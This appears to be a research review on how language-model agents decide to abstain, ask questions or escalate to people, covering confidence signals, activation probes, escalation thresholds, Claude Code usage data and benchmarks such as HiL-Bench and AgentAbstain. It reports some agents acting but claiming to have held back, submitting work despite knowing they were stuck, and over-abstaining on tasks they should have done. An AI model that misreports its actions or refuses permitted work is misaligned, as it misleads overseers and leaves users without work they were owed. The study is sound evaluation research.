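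Kumaran and colleagues also chose models and prompt wordings that produced enough abstention to analyze. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. Gemma hardly responded to the threshold instructions written for GPT-4o, so they generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain most at a threshold of 100%. The results show that confidence can guide abstention once a prompt gets a model to abstain. This is compatible with the weak response to penalties described earlier, where the prompts rarely got models to abstain.

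### Stated confidence and the decision to commit

Verbalized confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models, beyond what token probabilities predicted. This is odd, because it was much worse than token probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.60.

Kumaran's follow-up paper, dated June 2026, examined this question. A model first answered a question and then, in a separate call, rated its confidence in words or as a number from 0 to 100. Neither prompt mentioned abstaining. Later, the model saw the question and its answer again and chose either to commit, by showing the answer to a user, or to abstain, by replying "I don't know". The first experiments used Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B without reasoning, on factual questions and on harder science questions, making eight combinations of model and question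 type.

The same confidence rating can predict two outcomes: whether the answer is right, and whether the model later stands by it. Kumaran defines the decision–truth gap as

AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness.

A positive gap means the signal is better at predicting what the model will do than whether the model is right. For example, Gemma 4's confidence ratings in words on the factual questions had an AUROC of 0.53 for correctness, close to guessing, and 0.80 for the later decision.

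| | AUROC for correctness | Range of the decision–truth gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence, in words | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Verbalized confidence, as a number | 0.50 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Token-probability confidence | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

The median for numerical ratings excludes Gemma 4 on the science questions, where it rated nearly every answer 100. The token-probability gap was not always small. For GPT-4o on the factual questions, it was +0.10, close to the +0.12 gap for confidence expressed in words.

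In every combination, the models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points. GPT-4o abstained on 85% of its wrong answers to the factual questions, but also on 65% of its right ones.

### Two explanations for the gap

The gap can be positive even when the stated confidence is accurate. The earlier agent, for example, has a 20% chance of success on three quarters of its tasks and an 80% chance on the rest, and it states exactly those probabilities. If it commits whenever its confidence is above 50%, its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. With this mix of tasks, the AUROC for success is only about 0.75, because luck affects the outcome. The gap is therefore about 0.25, close to the largest in the table (+0.26).

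Kumaran therefore compares two explanations. In one, stated confidence is a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model abstains when the estimate is too low. In the other, stated confidence combines an estimate of correctness with a separate readiness to commit to an answer, which is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

To separate the two explanations, he uses token-probability confidence as a stand-in for the model's evidence that its answer is correct. For each model and set of questions, he fits a straight line that predicts stated confidence from token-probability confidence, then keeps the residual, the part of stated confidence that the line doesn't predict. He argues that if stated confidence is only a noisy estimate, the residual is noise and should predict neither correctness nor the decision. If stated confidence also includes a readiness to commit, the residual should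 predict the decision but not correctness.

For confidence stated in words, the part that token probabilities couldn't predict had a median AUROC of 0.49 for correctness, which is chance, and 0.64 for the decision. In the reverse analysis, the part of token-probability confidence that stated confidence couldn't predict had an AUROC of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for the decision. Kumaran concludes that token probabilities mainly reflect evidence for the answer, while stated confidence also reflects a readiness to commit.

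The test is less decisive than this suggests, because its prediction for the first explanation depends on where the noise enters. If noise enters only when the model puts its confidence into words, the residual should predict nothing. But the noise could be in the estimate itself, and that estimate could produce both the rating and the decision. Then the residual would also predict the decision but not correctness, because an overestimate, for example, would both raise the rating and make the model commit.

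Kumaran also points out that the residual's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5 in several combinations, meaning that answers with lower residuals tended to be correct more often. He takes this as evidence against the first explanation, but it could be a side effect of the subtraction, which can remove more of the correctness signal than stated confidence contained.

Under both explanations, part of a model's stated confidence varies with its decision whether to commit to an answer and carries no information about whether the answer is right. Someone deciding when to check the model's work therefore shouldn't treat high stated confidence and a decision to commit as independent evidence that the answer is right.

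The gap was just as large in models that reason before answering. Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3 235B with reasoning had a positive gap for stated confidence in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16. Token probabilities were a poorer alternative for these models because a reasoning model has usually settled on its answer before writing it, so the final probabilities are nearly all close to 100%. Kumaran tried to avoid this by stopping the reasoning near the end and forcing an answer. Even so, stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of the seven combinations where he could measure both.

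### What the activations add

The Gemma models' activations showed little sign of containing information about errors that was missing from both kinds of confidence. Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4's activations immediately after its answer. The probe for correctness reached an AUROC of 0.66, about the same as a combination of the three confidence measures. In the earlier study, a probe on Gemma 3's activations just before the answer reached 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for token probabilities on the same questions.

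A probe on Gemma 4's activations, taken after it answered but before any mention of abstaining, predicted whether it would abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with about 0.82 for the confidence measures combined. The cases fell into two fairly distinct clusters. The smaller one contained 15.7% of cases, close to the 15.3% on which Gemma 4 later abstained. The direction in the activations that best predicted abstention was almost exactly perpendicular to the one that best predicted correctness. So whether Gemma 4 would abstain was largely determined before abstaining was mentioned, by factors that had little to do with whether its answer was right.

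Steering provides some evidence that Gemma 4 uses this information. Kumaran built one direction from stated confidence and another from token-probability confidence, and removed from each the part it shared with the other. Steering Gemma 4 towards low stated confidence made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high stated confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained. Steering with the token-probability direction also changed its decisions. Kumaran didn't run this test on Gemma 3 because the two directions were too similar to separate.

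### Predicting an agent's failure from its activations

Those experiments all used single questions. In agents, activations can predict failure before the agent's behavior shows much sign of it. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, in two environments. In TextCraft, an agent has to craft an item by following multi-step recipes. In WebShop, it searches a simulated online shop for a product that matches a request. Each model made 800 attempts in each environment, eight per crafting task and four per shopping task.

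Ruan and colleagues used a probe to predict whether an agent's attempt would fail, based on the activations at the last token of each of its first six actions. They tested the probe only on tasks outside its training data. For comparison, they trained a second predictor on visible behavior, including the average token probability of the actions, the amount of text so far and the number of error messages. This behavioral predictor was barely better than chance after the first action and became useful around the third or fourth, when more than a third of the attempts were already over. The probe generally did at least as well after one action as the behavioral predictor ever did. The exception was Llama-3.2-3B in WebShop, where the probe needed more than two actions to become informative. Adding the behavioral measures to the probe did not improve its predictions.

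Token probabilities had separated right from wrong answers fairly well on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single digit and needs no averaging, but they helped little here. Averaging over a whole action may hide the few tokens that matter, such as the product's name, among many predictable ones.

These results mix attempts at different tasks with repeated attempts at the same one, so a probe could do well just by detecting hard tasks. If so, it may be more useful for deciding whether to hand over a task at the start than for deciding whether to abandon an attempt, like the stated confidence of Hathidara's trained agent.

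Ruan and colleagues used the probes to stop attempts early. A successful attempt has to pass every check to finish. If each of two checks lets 98% of successful attempts continue, together they let through 98% if they stop the same ones and 96% if they stop different ones. The researchers therefore searched for the combination of thresholds that saved the most computation while letting a chosen share of successful attempts finish. With that share set at 90%, stopping early reduced the amount of generated text by 25% to 60%, depending on the model and environment. At 95%, the reduction was 14% to 45%. These savings also depend on how often the agents fail, so they don't directly measure how well the probes rank attempts. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where the signal was weak, the method mostly let attempts run.

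Guaranteeing that a stopping rule will lose few successes takes a lot of data. If the rule lets a successful attempt continue with probability ρ, it will let all n successes in a new sample continue with probability ρⁿ. A value of ρ can be ruled out with 95% confidence only if ρⁿ is below 0.05, so even a perfect record can't guarantee a pass rate above 0.05^(1/n). With 114 successes, that limit is 97.4%. Guaranteeing 99% takes 299 successes, or about 3,000 attempts by an agent that succeeds on a tenth of its tasks.

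The probes show that an agent's activations contain information early in a run that predicts whether it will fail, but not that the agent uses this information. Each probe is a separate classifier trained on the results of hundreds of attempts, and an agent may have no way of drawing the same conclusion from its own activations. Using such a probe also requires access to the activations, which customers of closed commercial models usually lack.

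### Information that doesn't reach the action

An agent can have the right information and still act against it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues studied this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026), using gpt-oss-20b in a small grid world. The agent has to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal, and it sees the whole grid before every move. The study covers the agent's beliefs about its position, the key and the door, but not whether it expects to succeed. In three failures the researchers describe, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it.

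To measure such inconsistencies, Okcu and colleagues estimate the agent's beliefs with probes and infer from its moves how much it values each position. The belief–action gap is the expected value of the best move, given the agent's beliefs, minus the expected value of the move it made. A second quantity, the value of perfect information, is how much the agent could expect to gain by learning its true situation before choosing the best move.

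Suppose an agent is 90% sure that it is in a place where going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 0, and gives a 10% chance to a place where the values are reversed. Going left has an expected value of 0.9 and going right 0.1, so going right produces a belief–action gap of 0.8. If the agent knew where it was, it could always get 1, so perfect information is worth 0.1. Escalating to ask where it is therefore makes sense only if asking reduces the payoff by less than 0.1. An agent with a large belief–action gap already knows enough to choose better, so asking for more information wouldn't fix the gap.

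Over 3,194 moves, reasoning reduced the average belief–action gap from 0.47 to 0.27. It seems to have helped the agent act on its beliefs without making them clearer. Before reasoning, the probes correctly detected whether the agent had the key 100% of the time and placed it within one cell of its true position 96% of the time. After reasoning, these figures fell to 90% and 61%. The value of perfect information rose from 0.21 to 0.31.

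The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the inferred values describe the agent's preferences poorly. They predicted 29% of its moves in new positions before reasoning and 45% after, compared with about 25% for guessing among four directions. If the values are wrong, a move can look inconsistent with the agent's beliefs when it reflects a preference that the researchers failed to infer. Some of the drop in the gap may therefore come from the inferred values fitting the agent's moves better after reasoning.

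The agent usually settled on a move about halfway through its reasoning, typically hundreds of tokens before it wrote down its decision, which leaves time for a monitor to intervene. When Okcu and colleagues gave the agent part of the reasoning from a different decision, its choice followed that reasoning. But editing its activations during reasoning gave them only limited control over its choice, even where probes could easily extract the information.

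Steering had a much stronger effect on Gemma's abstention. This may be because Gemma had to answer in a single token, so a change just before that token directly affected its choice. An agent that keeps reasoning can recover the original information from the prompt and its own text. If so, making a reasoning agent escalate by steering its confidence may be harder than the experiments on single questions suggest.

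## Escalation rates compared with measured accuracy

Researchers can also study escalation by comparing how often a model escalates with how often it is right, which doesn't require asking the model for its confidence or reading its activations. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did this with eight models, two from each of four families: Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-397B; GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini; Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick; and Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral Small 24B.

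The models had to predict real human decisions: whether a guest would keep or cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether crowd-workers would label a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. GPT-5-mini skipped the films because of a content filter. A prediction counted as right if it matched the recorded decision, so the person who takes over an escalated case is right by definition, as the simple cost rule assumes.

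### One loan application

In one example, an applicant wants $12,000 for debt consolidation. The applicant has been employed for five years and has a debt-to-income ratio of 14.3% and a credit score of 712. In most runs, the model also received a sentence that the researchers call the signal. They had trained a decision tree, a simple classifier that splits cases by their features, and they based each signal on one of its splits. According to one signal, lenders approved 91% of applications with credit scores above 700, which include this one.

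In the first turn, the model explains its reasoning in one sentence and predicts approval or rejection. In the second turn, it sees its prediction and either implements it or escalates to a human. If it predicted approval and relies on the signal, it should give that prediction a 91% chance of being correct. Implementing is then the better choice unless an error is more than about 11 times as bad as an escalation. The standard instructions didn't specify how bad either was, so neither choice was wrong.

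DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju ran 250 cases per condition, where a condition is a group of cases that share a feature, such as a credit score above 700.

### Implicit thresholds

Accuracy differed between conditions, so the researchers could plot each model's escalation rate against its accuracy. For each model, they fitted a straight line to the points from all four datasets and defined the model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which that line crosses 50% escalation. If a model escalates 80% of cases at 60% accuracy and 20% at 90% accuracy, for example, its implicit threshold is 75%.

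All eight models escalated less as accuracy rose, but their thresholds differed greatly. The last column of the table gives the cost ratio for which each threshold would be the best choice.

| | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, relative to escalating, that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
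| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A model with a high threshold escalates even when it is likely to be right. (The paper's introduction reverses high and low.) According to the fitted lines, GPT-5-mini would implement most predictions like the one about the loan applicant, GPT-5-nano would escalate about half, and Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B would escalate most.

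A threshold above 100% means that the line is still above 50% escalation at 100% accuracy. No cost ratio justifies escalating predictions that are certain to be right, so if the lines still describe the models' behavior at that point, these two models escalate too much on the easiest cases.

Neither model size nor model family predicted the escalation threshold. GPT-5-mini's threshold was 38 points lower than GPT-5-nano's, while the larger Qwen model's was 25 points higher than the smaller one's. A company that upgrades to a larger model from the same developer could therefore have far more or far fewer cases escalated to its staff.

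The thresholds describe average tendencies. If a model switched sharply from escalating to implementing, its curve would drop from 100% to 0% at one point, but several of the measured curves went up and down. When the line is shallow, small changes in the escalation rate also move the crossing point a lot. If escalation falls by only half a percentage point for each point of accuracy, a model that escalates 5 points more often at every accuracy level appears to have a threshold 10 points higher.

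### Inferred self-estimates

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then left out the signal, so the model had only the applicant's details and its own sense of how good its prediction was. To infer how accurate the model believed it was, they found the accuracy at which it escalates equally often with the signal. If the model in the example escalates 40% of cases without the signal, the matching accuracy is 80%. If it is actually right 70% of the time, it is 10 points overconfident.

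By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of the 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. If the direction of the errors were random, the share would be about half. The count gives a 1-point gap the same weight as a 41-point gap, the largest for Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3.5-9B, Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 4 Maverick were each overconfident in 75% to 92% of conditions, while Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were mostly underconfident.

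The models' average accuracy was between 75% and 80%, but their average self-estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was nearly right only because its errors offset each other. As described earlier, its estimates were up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on Wikipedia comments.

A model escalates more often when it underestimates its accuracy and less often when it overestimates it. GPT-5-mini, whose threshold is 53%, would escalate about half of a group of loans if it estimated its accuracy on them at 52%, even if its actual accuracy were 90%. If it estimated its accuracy on a group of comments at 82%, it would implement most of its predictions, even if only 55% of them were correct. A user who checked only the averages would miss both problems.

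DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju conclude that a model's belief about its accuracy and its threshold are largely independent. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, had the highest self-estimate but still escalated more than half of its cases. Eight models are too few to settle this, and the two quantities also share a source of error. If the escalation curve is a straight line, then

self-estimate = implicit threshold + (50% − escalation rate without the signal)/s,

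where s is how many points the escalation rate falls for each point of accuracy. In the example this gives 75% + 10%/2 = 80%. If the fitted threshold is 5 points too high and the slope is right, the self-estimate is 5 points too high as well.

### Whether the signal changes only belief

The inference assumes that the signal changes the model's belief about its accuracy but not its threshold. But a model might also raise its threshold when it has no statistics, since a lack of data can seem like a reason to ask a person. Suppose the model in the example still believes it is right 80% of the time, but its threshold is 10 points higher without the signal. It then escalates 60% of cases, as it would with a signal and an accuracy of 70%. The researchers would infer a self-estimate of 70% and conclude that the model is calibrated, although it is 10 points overconfident.

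A model might also discount the stated accuracy, because that figure describes a whole group of applicants, while the model can see one applicant's job and debts. Suppose its own estimate is halfway between the stated accuracy and 60%, and it escalates when that estimate is below 75%. It would then escalate whenever the stated accuracy is below 90%, so its implicit threshold would appear to be 90%. Some of the high thresholds in the table may therefore reflect this discounting as well as caution.

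Results on a fifth dataset, which the researchers used as a check, suggest that escalation depends on more than accuracy. The models had to predict which group of people a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. With the signal, Qwen3.5-9B was right 61% of the time. Its threshold of 56% implies that it should have escalated fewer than half of these cases, but it escalated 68%. Without the signal, it escalated a similar share, 71%.

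DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju consider such high rates appropriate because these dilemmas have no objectively correct answer. That is a fair defence of the models' behavior, but it weakens the method. If a model escalates moral dilemmas more readily than loans at the same accuracy, a line fitted to several kinds of task can't reliably convert its escalation rate on one of them into an estimate of how accurate it believes it is. The researchers don't say whether they inferred the self-estimates from the pooled line or from a separate curve for each dataset. If they used the pooled line, GPT-5-mini's apparent underconfidence about loans could partly reflect a greater willingness to leave decisions about people's money to a human.

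The uneven curves also make the inferred values ambiguous, because a curve that falls and then rises again can match one escalation rate to several accuracies. The protocol didn't ask the models to state their confidence, which would have provided a check on those values.

### Groups and individual cases

Even a correct inference about groups wouldn't show that a model escalates the cases within them that it is likely to get wrong. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 loans and escalates 20. If it escalates the 20 it got wrong, every prediction it implements is right. If it escalates 20 that it got right, only 60 of the remaining 80 are right, or 75%, compared with 80% if it had never escalated. In both cases the group has an accuracy of 80% and an escalation rate of 20%.

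The researchers' score for individual decisions, which they use to compare prompts and training methods, has the same limitation. When an error counts as four times as bad as an escalation, the score treats escalation as correct whenever accuracy for the condition is below 75%, even if that particular prediction was right. But the researchers have released their data, so it should be possible to compare the accuracy of implemented and escalated predictions within each condition. All cases in a condition come with the same accuracy figure, so any difference would have to be due to the model's own judgment of the case.

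Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether 17 models released between February 2024 and August 2025 delegated questions they had previously got wrong. Each model first answered a set of factual or scientific questions. It then played a game in which it could answer each question itself or delegate it to a teammate whose earlier results it had seen. Its goal was to get as many right answers as possible for the team.

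The models' choices to answer or delegate were only weakly related to whether they would get the question right. After controls for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and question length, the correlation between getting a question right and choosing to answer it was at most 0.3. If a model gets half the questions right and delegates half, a simple correlation of 0.3 means it delegates 65% of the questions it would get wrong and 35% of those it would get right. Few models showed a significant correlation on all four sets of questions, though newer models generally did better.

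These controls understate the result for a user, who doesn't care whether a model recognises a hard question from its length or from its own uncertainty. The comparison also relies on a single earlier answer to each question, which is a noisy measure of how likely the model is to fail. When Ackerman used the spread of the model's token probabilities instead, the highest correlation was nearly 0.5, but this correlation measures whether the model's choices follow an internal signal, not whether it escalates the questions it would get wrong.

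Some models rarely delegated even when the teammate had got every earlier question right. Ackerman suggests that their later training made them less likely to delegate, and that this may explain the weak result for GPT-5 without reasoning. A model with this tendency would have a low implicit threshold whatever its estimate of its own accuracy.

*Nudgeability* provides similar evidence. Nine open models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families could answer a question themselves or call a search or retrieval tool. In 17 of 18 combinations of model and task, they called the tool more often on questions they failed without it than on questions they solved, but the median difference was only 5.6 percentage points. Even when the prompt offered a free expert who was always correct, the models answered 64% to 96% of the reading-comprehension questions themselves, although they had been right on only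 51% to 83% without help.

The expressions of doubt and confidence described earlier changed how often these models delegated but barely improved which cases they delegated. A median of 42% of the changed choices went in the right direction, 2 percentage points more than if the changes had fallen on questions at random. Similarly, all eight models escalated less as accuracy rose, but within each condition they could still have been choosing almost at random which cases to escalate.

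### Clarification questions in Claude Code

Data from everyday use cover longer and more varied work than these experiments. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed about 500,000 interactive sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more often as tasks became more complex, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more often on complex tasks, but the increase was smaller. Overall, Claude Code stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

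Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that Claude is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty, but adds that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent presents a plan before it changes anything, may also affect the results.

Task complexity is a poor substitute for the failure rate. An agent with a precise specification and thorough tests may reliably build a program as complex as a compiler, while a one-line fix can fail because of a function the agent never looked at. Without failure rates, it is also hard to judge the size of the increase in questions. Asking twice as many questions on the most complex tasks would be a weak response if Claude Code failed on 40% of them and 5% of the simplest ones, but a strong response if the rates were 25% and 20%. Complex tasks also involve more decisions, so an agent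 that asked at random moments would still ask more questions on them.

Many of the questions may have had little to do with the risk of failure. For example, an agent may be right to ask for approval before deleting a file even if it is certain it can delete it. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for a sample of stops. Claude Code stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), then to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%), ask for missing credentials or access (12%), and get approval for an action (11%).

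Newer data from outside Anthropic conflict with the company's comparison of questions and interruptions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who published their records of working with coding agents, about 69% of them with Claude Code. Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. Anthropic's interruption rates are somewhat higher, at about 5% of turns for new users and 9% for experienced ones, but Baumann and colleagues identify the number of questions as the surprising difference, because Claude Code asked far fewer than Anthropic reports.

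Part of this difference may come from what the two studies counted. Baumann and colleagues' example of a clarification is a call to Claude Code's question tool. If they counted only such calls, they missed any questions the agent asked in ordinary text. The users also differed. Those in Baumann and colleagues' study were early adopters working on public code, and about 16% of the sessions came from a single project, the tool that records them. Given the later dates, the models probably differed too.

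In the *SWE-chat* data, a security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when agents wrote virtually all of the committed code, compared with 0.15 when people and agents both contributed and 0.12 when people wrote everything. Yet Claude Code asked questions at almost the same rate in all three kinds of session. This is some evidence that its questions do not closely track risk, but the comparison is again between groups, and code can contain a vulnerability and still do what the user requested.

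### A record that could test tracking

To test this directly, we would need to know, for each point at which the agent could have asked a question, whether it asked and how likely it was to fail without asking. Usage logs show whether it asked, but not how likely it was to fail otherwise, because the user's answer changes what happens next. Suppose an agent asks a question in 100 sessions that would all have failed without one, and the answers rescue 90 of them. In another 900 sessions it asks nothing and succeeds in 720. The success rate is then 90% with a question and 80% without one, so the agent seems to ask about the easier tasks, even though it asked only in sessions that would otherwise have failed.

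Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates outcomes for about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A classifier judged whether the user had succeeded, and a stricter measure also required hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed work. Linking these outcomes to clarification questions would be useful but would not remove the problem of rescued sessions.

Differences between users could also create a misleading correlation between questions and failure. Sessions with apparent novices met the stricter standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate expertise. If novices also write vaguer requests and therefore get more questions, questions will be more common in failing sessions even if Claude Code asks them at random within each group of users.

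The *SWE-chat* data omit sessions in which the user abandoned the agent's work entirely. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average success rating would fall from 73 to 59 out of 100 if a fifth of all sessions had been abandoned in this way and scored zero. If an agent failed without asking for help and the user then gave up, the session would be missing, which could make the agent's choices about when to ask look better than they were.

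Replaying sessions would solve the problem of rescued sessions. Researchers could restore the code and conversation to the moment before a question, block the question, let the agent continue alone several times, and grade the results with hidden tests. They would do the same for a random sample of moments when the agent did not ask. If the agent tends to ask when it is likely to fail, replays from the moments when it asked should fail more often, even among tasks of similar complexity and users of similar expertise. Replaying the moments when it asked with the user's real answer would show how many failures the questions prevented. Part of the groundwork exists, since Baumann and colleagues report that other researchers have turned *SWE-chat* sessions into executable tasks with a simulated user.

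## Whether agents ask when missing information makes failure nearly certain

Researchers can control how likely an agent is to fail instead of measuring it. They take a task the agent can normally do, remove or contradict a fact it needs, and make sure it can't find or guess the correct information. An agent that proceeds without asking will then almost always fail, so it should escalate whenever an error would be worse than asking the questions needed to prevent it.

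### Asking about missing facts

Trinh and colleagues built HiL-Bench in this way. Its 300 tasks contain 1,131 "blockers", usually three to five per task. In 42% of the blockers, a necessary fact is missing, such as the definition of a "quick" pit stop in the earlier example. In 36% the request has several reasonable meanings, and in 22% the instructions contradict each other or the facts. The rules exclude anything an experienced developer could guess, for example a limit of three retries, so agents that cannot ask almost never succeed.

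The agents in the main test had a tool for asking a simulated person. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compared each question with the blockers. If the question targeted one of them, the tool returned the missing fact, and otherwise it replied that the question was irrelevant. Each question could resolve only one blocker. Trinh and colleagues score the questions as follows:

question precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

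blocker recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80%, a precision of 8% and an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

In the table, "solved" means that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| | Database: recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Solved | Coding: recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Solved |
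|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 22% | 5% | 24% | 57% | 33% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 32% | 17% | 27% | 52% | 36% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 44% | 35% | 36% | 48% | 41% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 57% | 39% | 35% | 26% | 30% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 69% | 59% | 27% | 55% | 43% | 48% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63% | 43% | 51% | 39% | 35% | 27% | 31% | 15% |

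GPT-5.3-Codex asked roughly one question per database task, although these tasks had four blockers on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per task, but nearly two thirds of them were irrelevant. GPT-5.5 resolved twice as large a share of the coding blockers as GPT-5.4, but Claude Opus 4.7 hardly improved on Opus 4.6.

Recall is a better measure of how often the agents asked for what they needed than the share of tasks solved, because one unresolved blocker is enough to make a task fail. If an agent had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, it would resolve all four in only 14% of attempts. With three attempts per task, it would resolve all four at least once on 36% of tasks, close to the 39% that Opus 4.6 solved.

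Ask-F1 can also give the same score to agents with very different chances of success. Suppose a task has four blockers. One agent resolves all of them with eight questions, while another asks two questions and resolves two blockers. Both have an Ask-F1 of 67%, but the second agent will almost certainly fail. The first agent did better if an error is worse than asking six extra questions.

The tool that simulates a person may make recall look slightly too low, because the model behind it recognised only 91% of relevant questions in a validation test. A human colleague might also answer a broad question that the tool would reject, or clear up two problems at once.

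An agent can't ask about a gap it hasn't found, and most of these gaps appear only once it starts working. When Trinh and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the database requests but no access to the databases or their documentation, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Low recall may therefore mean that an agent didn't look far enough to find the gap, or found it and guessed.

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify failed runs. They conclude that the GPT models rarely detected the missing information, while Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. The evidence about Opus 4.6 is limited. Among database failures that involved pursuing the wrong goal or inventing facts, it submitted work despite recognising that it was stuck in 9 of 20 runs when it had no way to ask, and in 8 of 20 when it could ask.

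### Pairs of tasks

Every task in HiL-Bench has something missing, so the results can't show whether an agent also asks needless questions when it has all the facts. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail of the instructions, the tools or the data, so that the agent should act in one and refuse or ask in the other. In one task where the agent should refuse or ask, the user wants a new flight in the same cabin class as before and also in a different one.

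Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the agent acts on the should-act version and abstains on the should-abstain version. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, because it gets one version of every pair wrong. An agent that acts at random with probability a, whatever the task, gets both versions right with probability a(1 − a), which is at most 25%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest paired accuracy of the 17 models, at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 had 59.4%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the should-act versions correctly and 59.1% of the should-abstain versions. Gemini handled 90.5% and 65.4% correctly. Opus was the only model that did better on the should-abstain versions, with 79.0% correct compared with 76.5% of the should-act versions.

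These scores depend on what counts as abstaining. In 17.8% of the should-abstain runs, the agent did not act but also didn't explain the problem or ask anything, which Liu and colleagues count as a failure. Counting it as a success would raise the best paired accuracy to 74.7%. The stricter rule is better for measuring escalation, since a user who hears nothing doesn't know that the agent needs an answer. In another 19.7% of the should-abstain runs, the agent went ahead, and in 2.6% it acted but claimed to have held back.

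An agent's choice can also change from one run to the next. Across three runs of each task where the agent should abstain, the result varied on 16% of tasks for GPT-5.5 and 37% for Kimi K2.5.

### Abstention and ability

Liu and colleagues conclude that the ability to abstain is largely independent of the ability to solve tasks. Within each model, success on the version of a task where it should act hardly predicted success on the paired version where it should abstain. The correlation averaged −0.10 and was not significantly positive for any model.

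This evidence is weaker than it seems. An agent passes most should-act tasks by taking the required action, even if it does the rest of the work badly, so the score partly measures willingness to act. An agent that is especially willing to act on a given task will tend to get the should-act version right and the other version wrong. This lowers the correlation, even if more capable agents are better at telling the two versions apart.

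Liu and colleagues also calculate a measure that separates discrimination from willingness to act:

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is how often the agent abstains when it should, F is how often it abstains when it should act, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. An agent that can't tell the versions apart has a d′ of zero. The values ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They rose from 1.49 to 2.06 between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 1.37 to 1.78 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro, by contrast, was barely better than V3.2 at telling the versions apart but more inclined to act. Greater capability may therefore help in some model families, though it clearly doesn't guarantee better abstention.

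The d′ values of 0.99 and 2.06 correspond to AUROCs of about 0.76 and 0.93 if the inclination to abstain is normally distributed with equal variance on the two kinds of task. Coding agents' estimates of their own success, discussed earlier, mostly had AUROCs between 0.5 and 0.65. The models and tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that agents spot planted defects more easily than they predict ordinary failures.

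Instructions had a more consistent effect on the models' willingness to act than on their ability to tell when they should act. Liu and colleagues told three models to check each request before acting, and to refuse or ask if any check failed. Paired accuracy rose from 40% to 63% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 37% to 58% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and both models also became better at telling the versions of a task they should do from those they shouldn't. But paired accuracy fell from 59% to 51% for Opus 4.7, which abstained on 41% of the tasks it should have done, up from 19%.

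In runs where they should have abstained, the models did so about equally often when the task required changing something, such as a booking (63%), and when it required only a report (62%). Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that models aren't more careful when they have to change something. However, the cost rule predicts little difference here. When failure is nearly certain, an agent should escalate even if an error is only slightly worse than an unnecessary question, so higher stakes would change the right choice only when failure is less likely.

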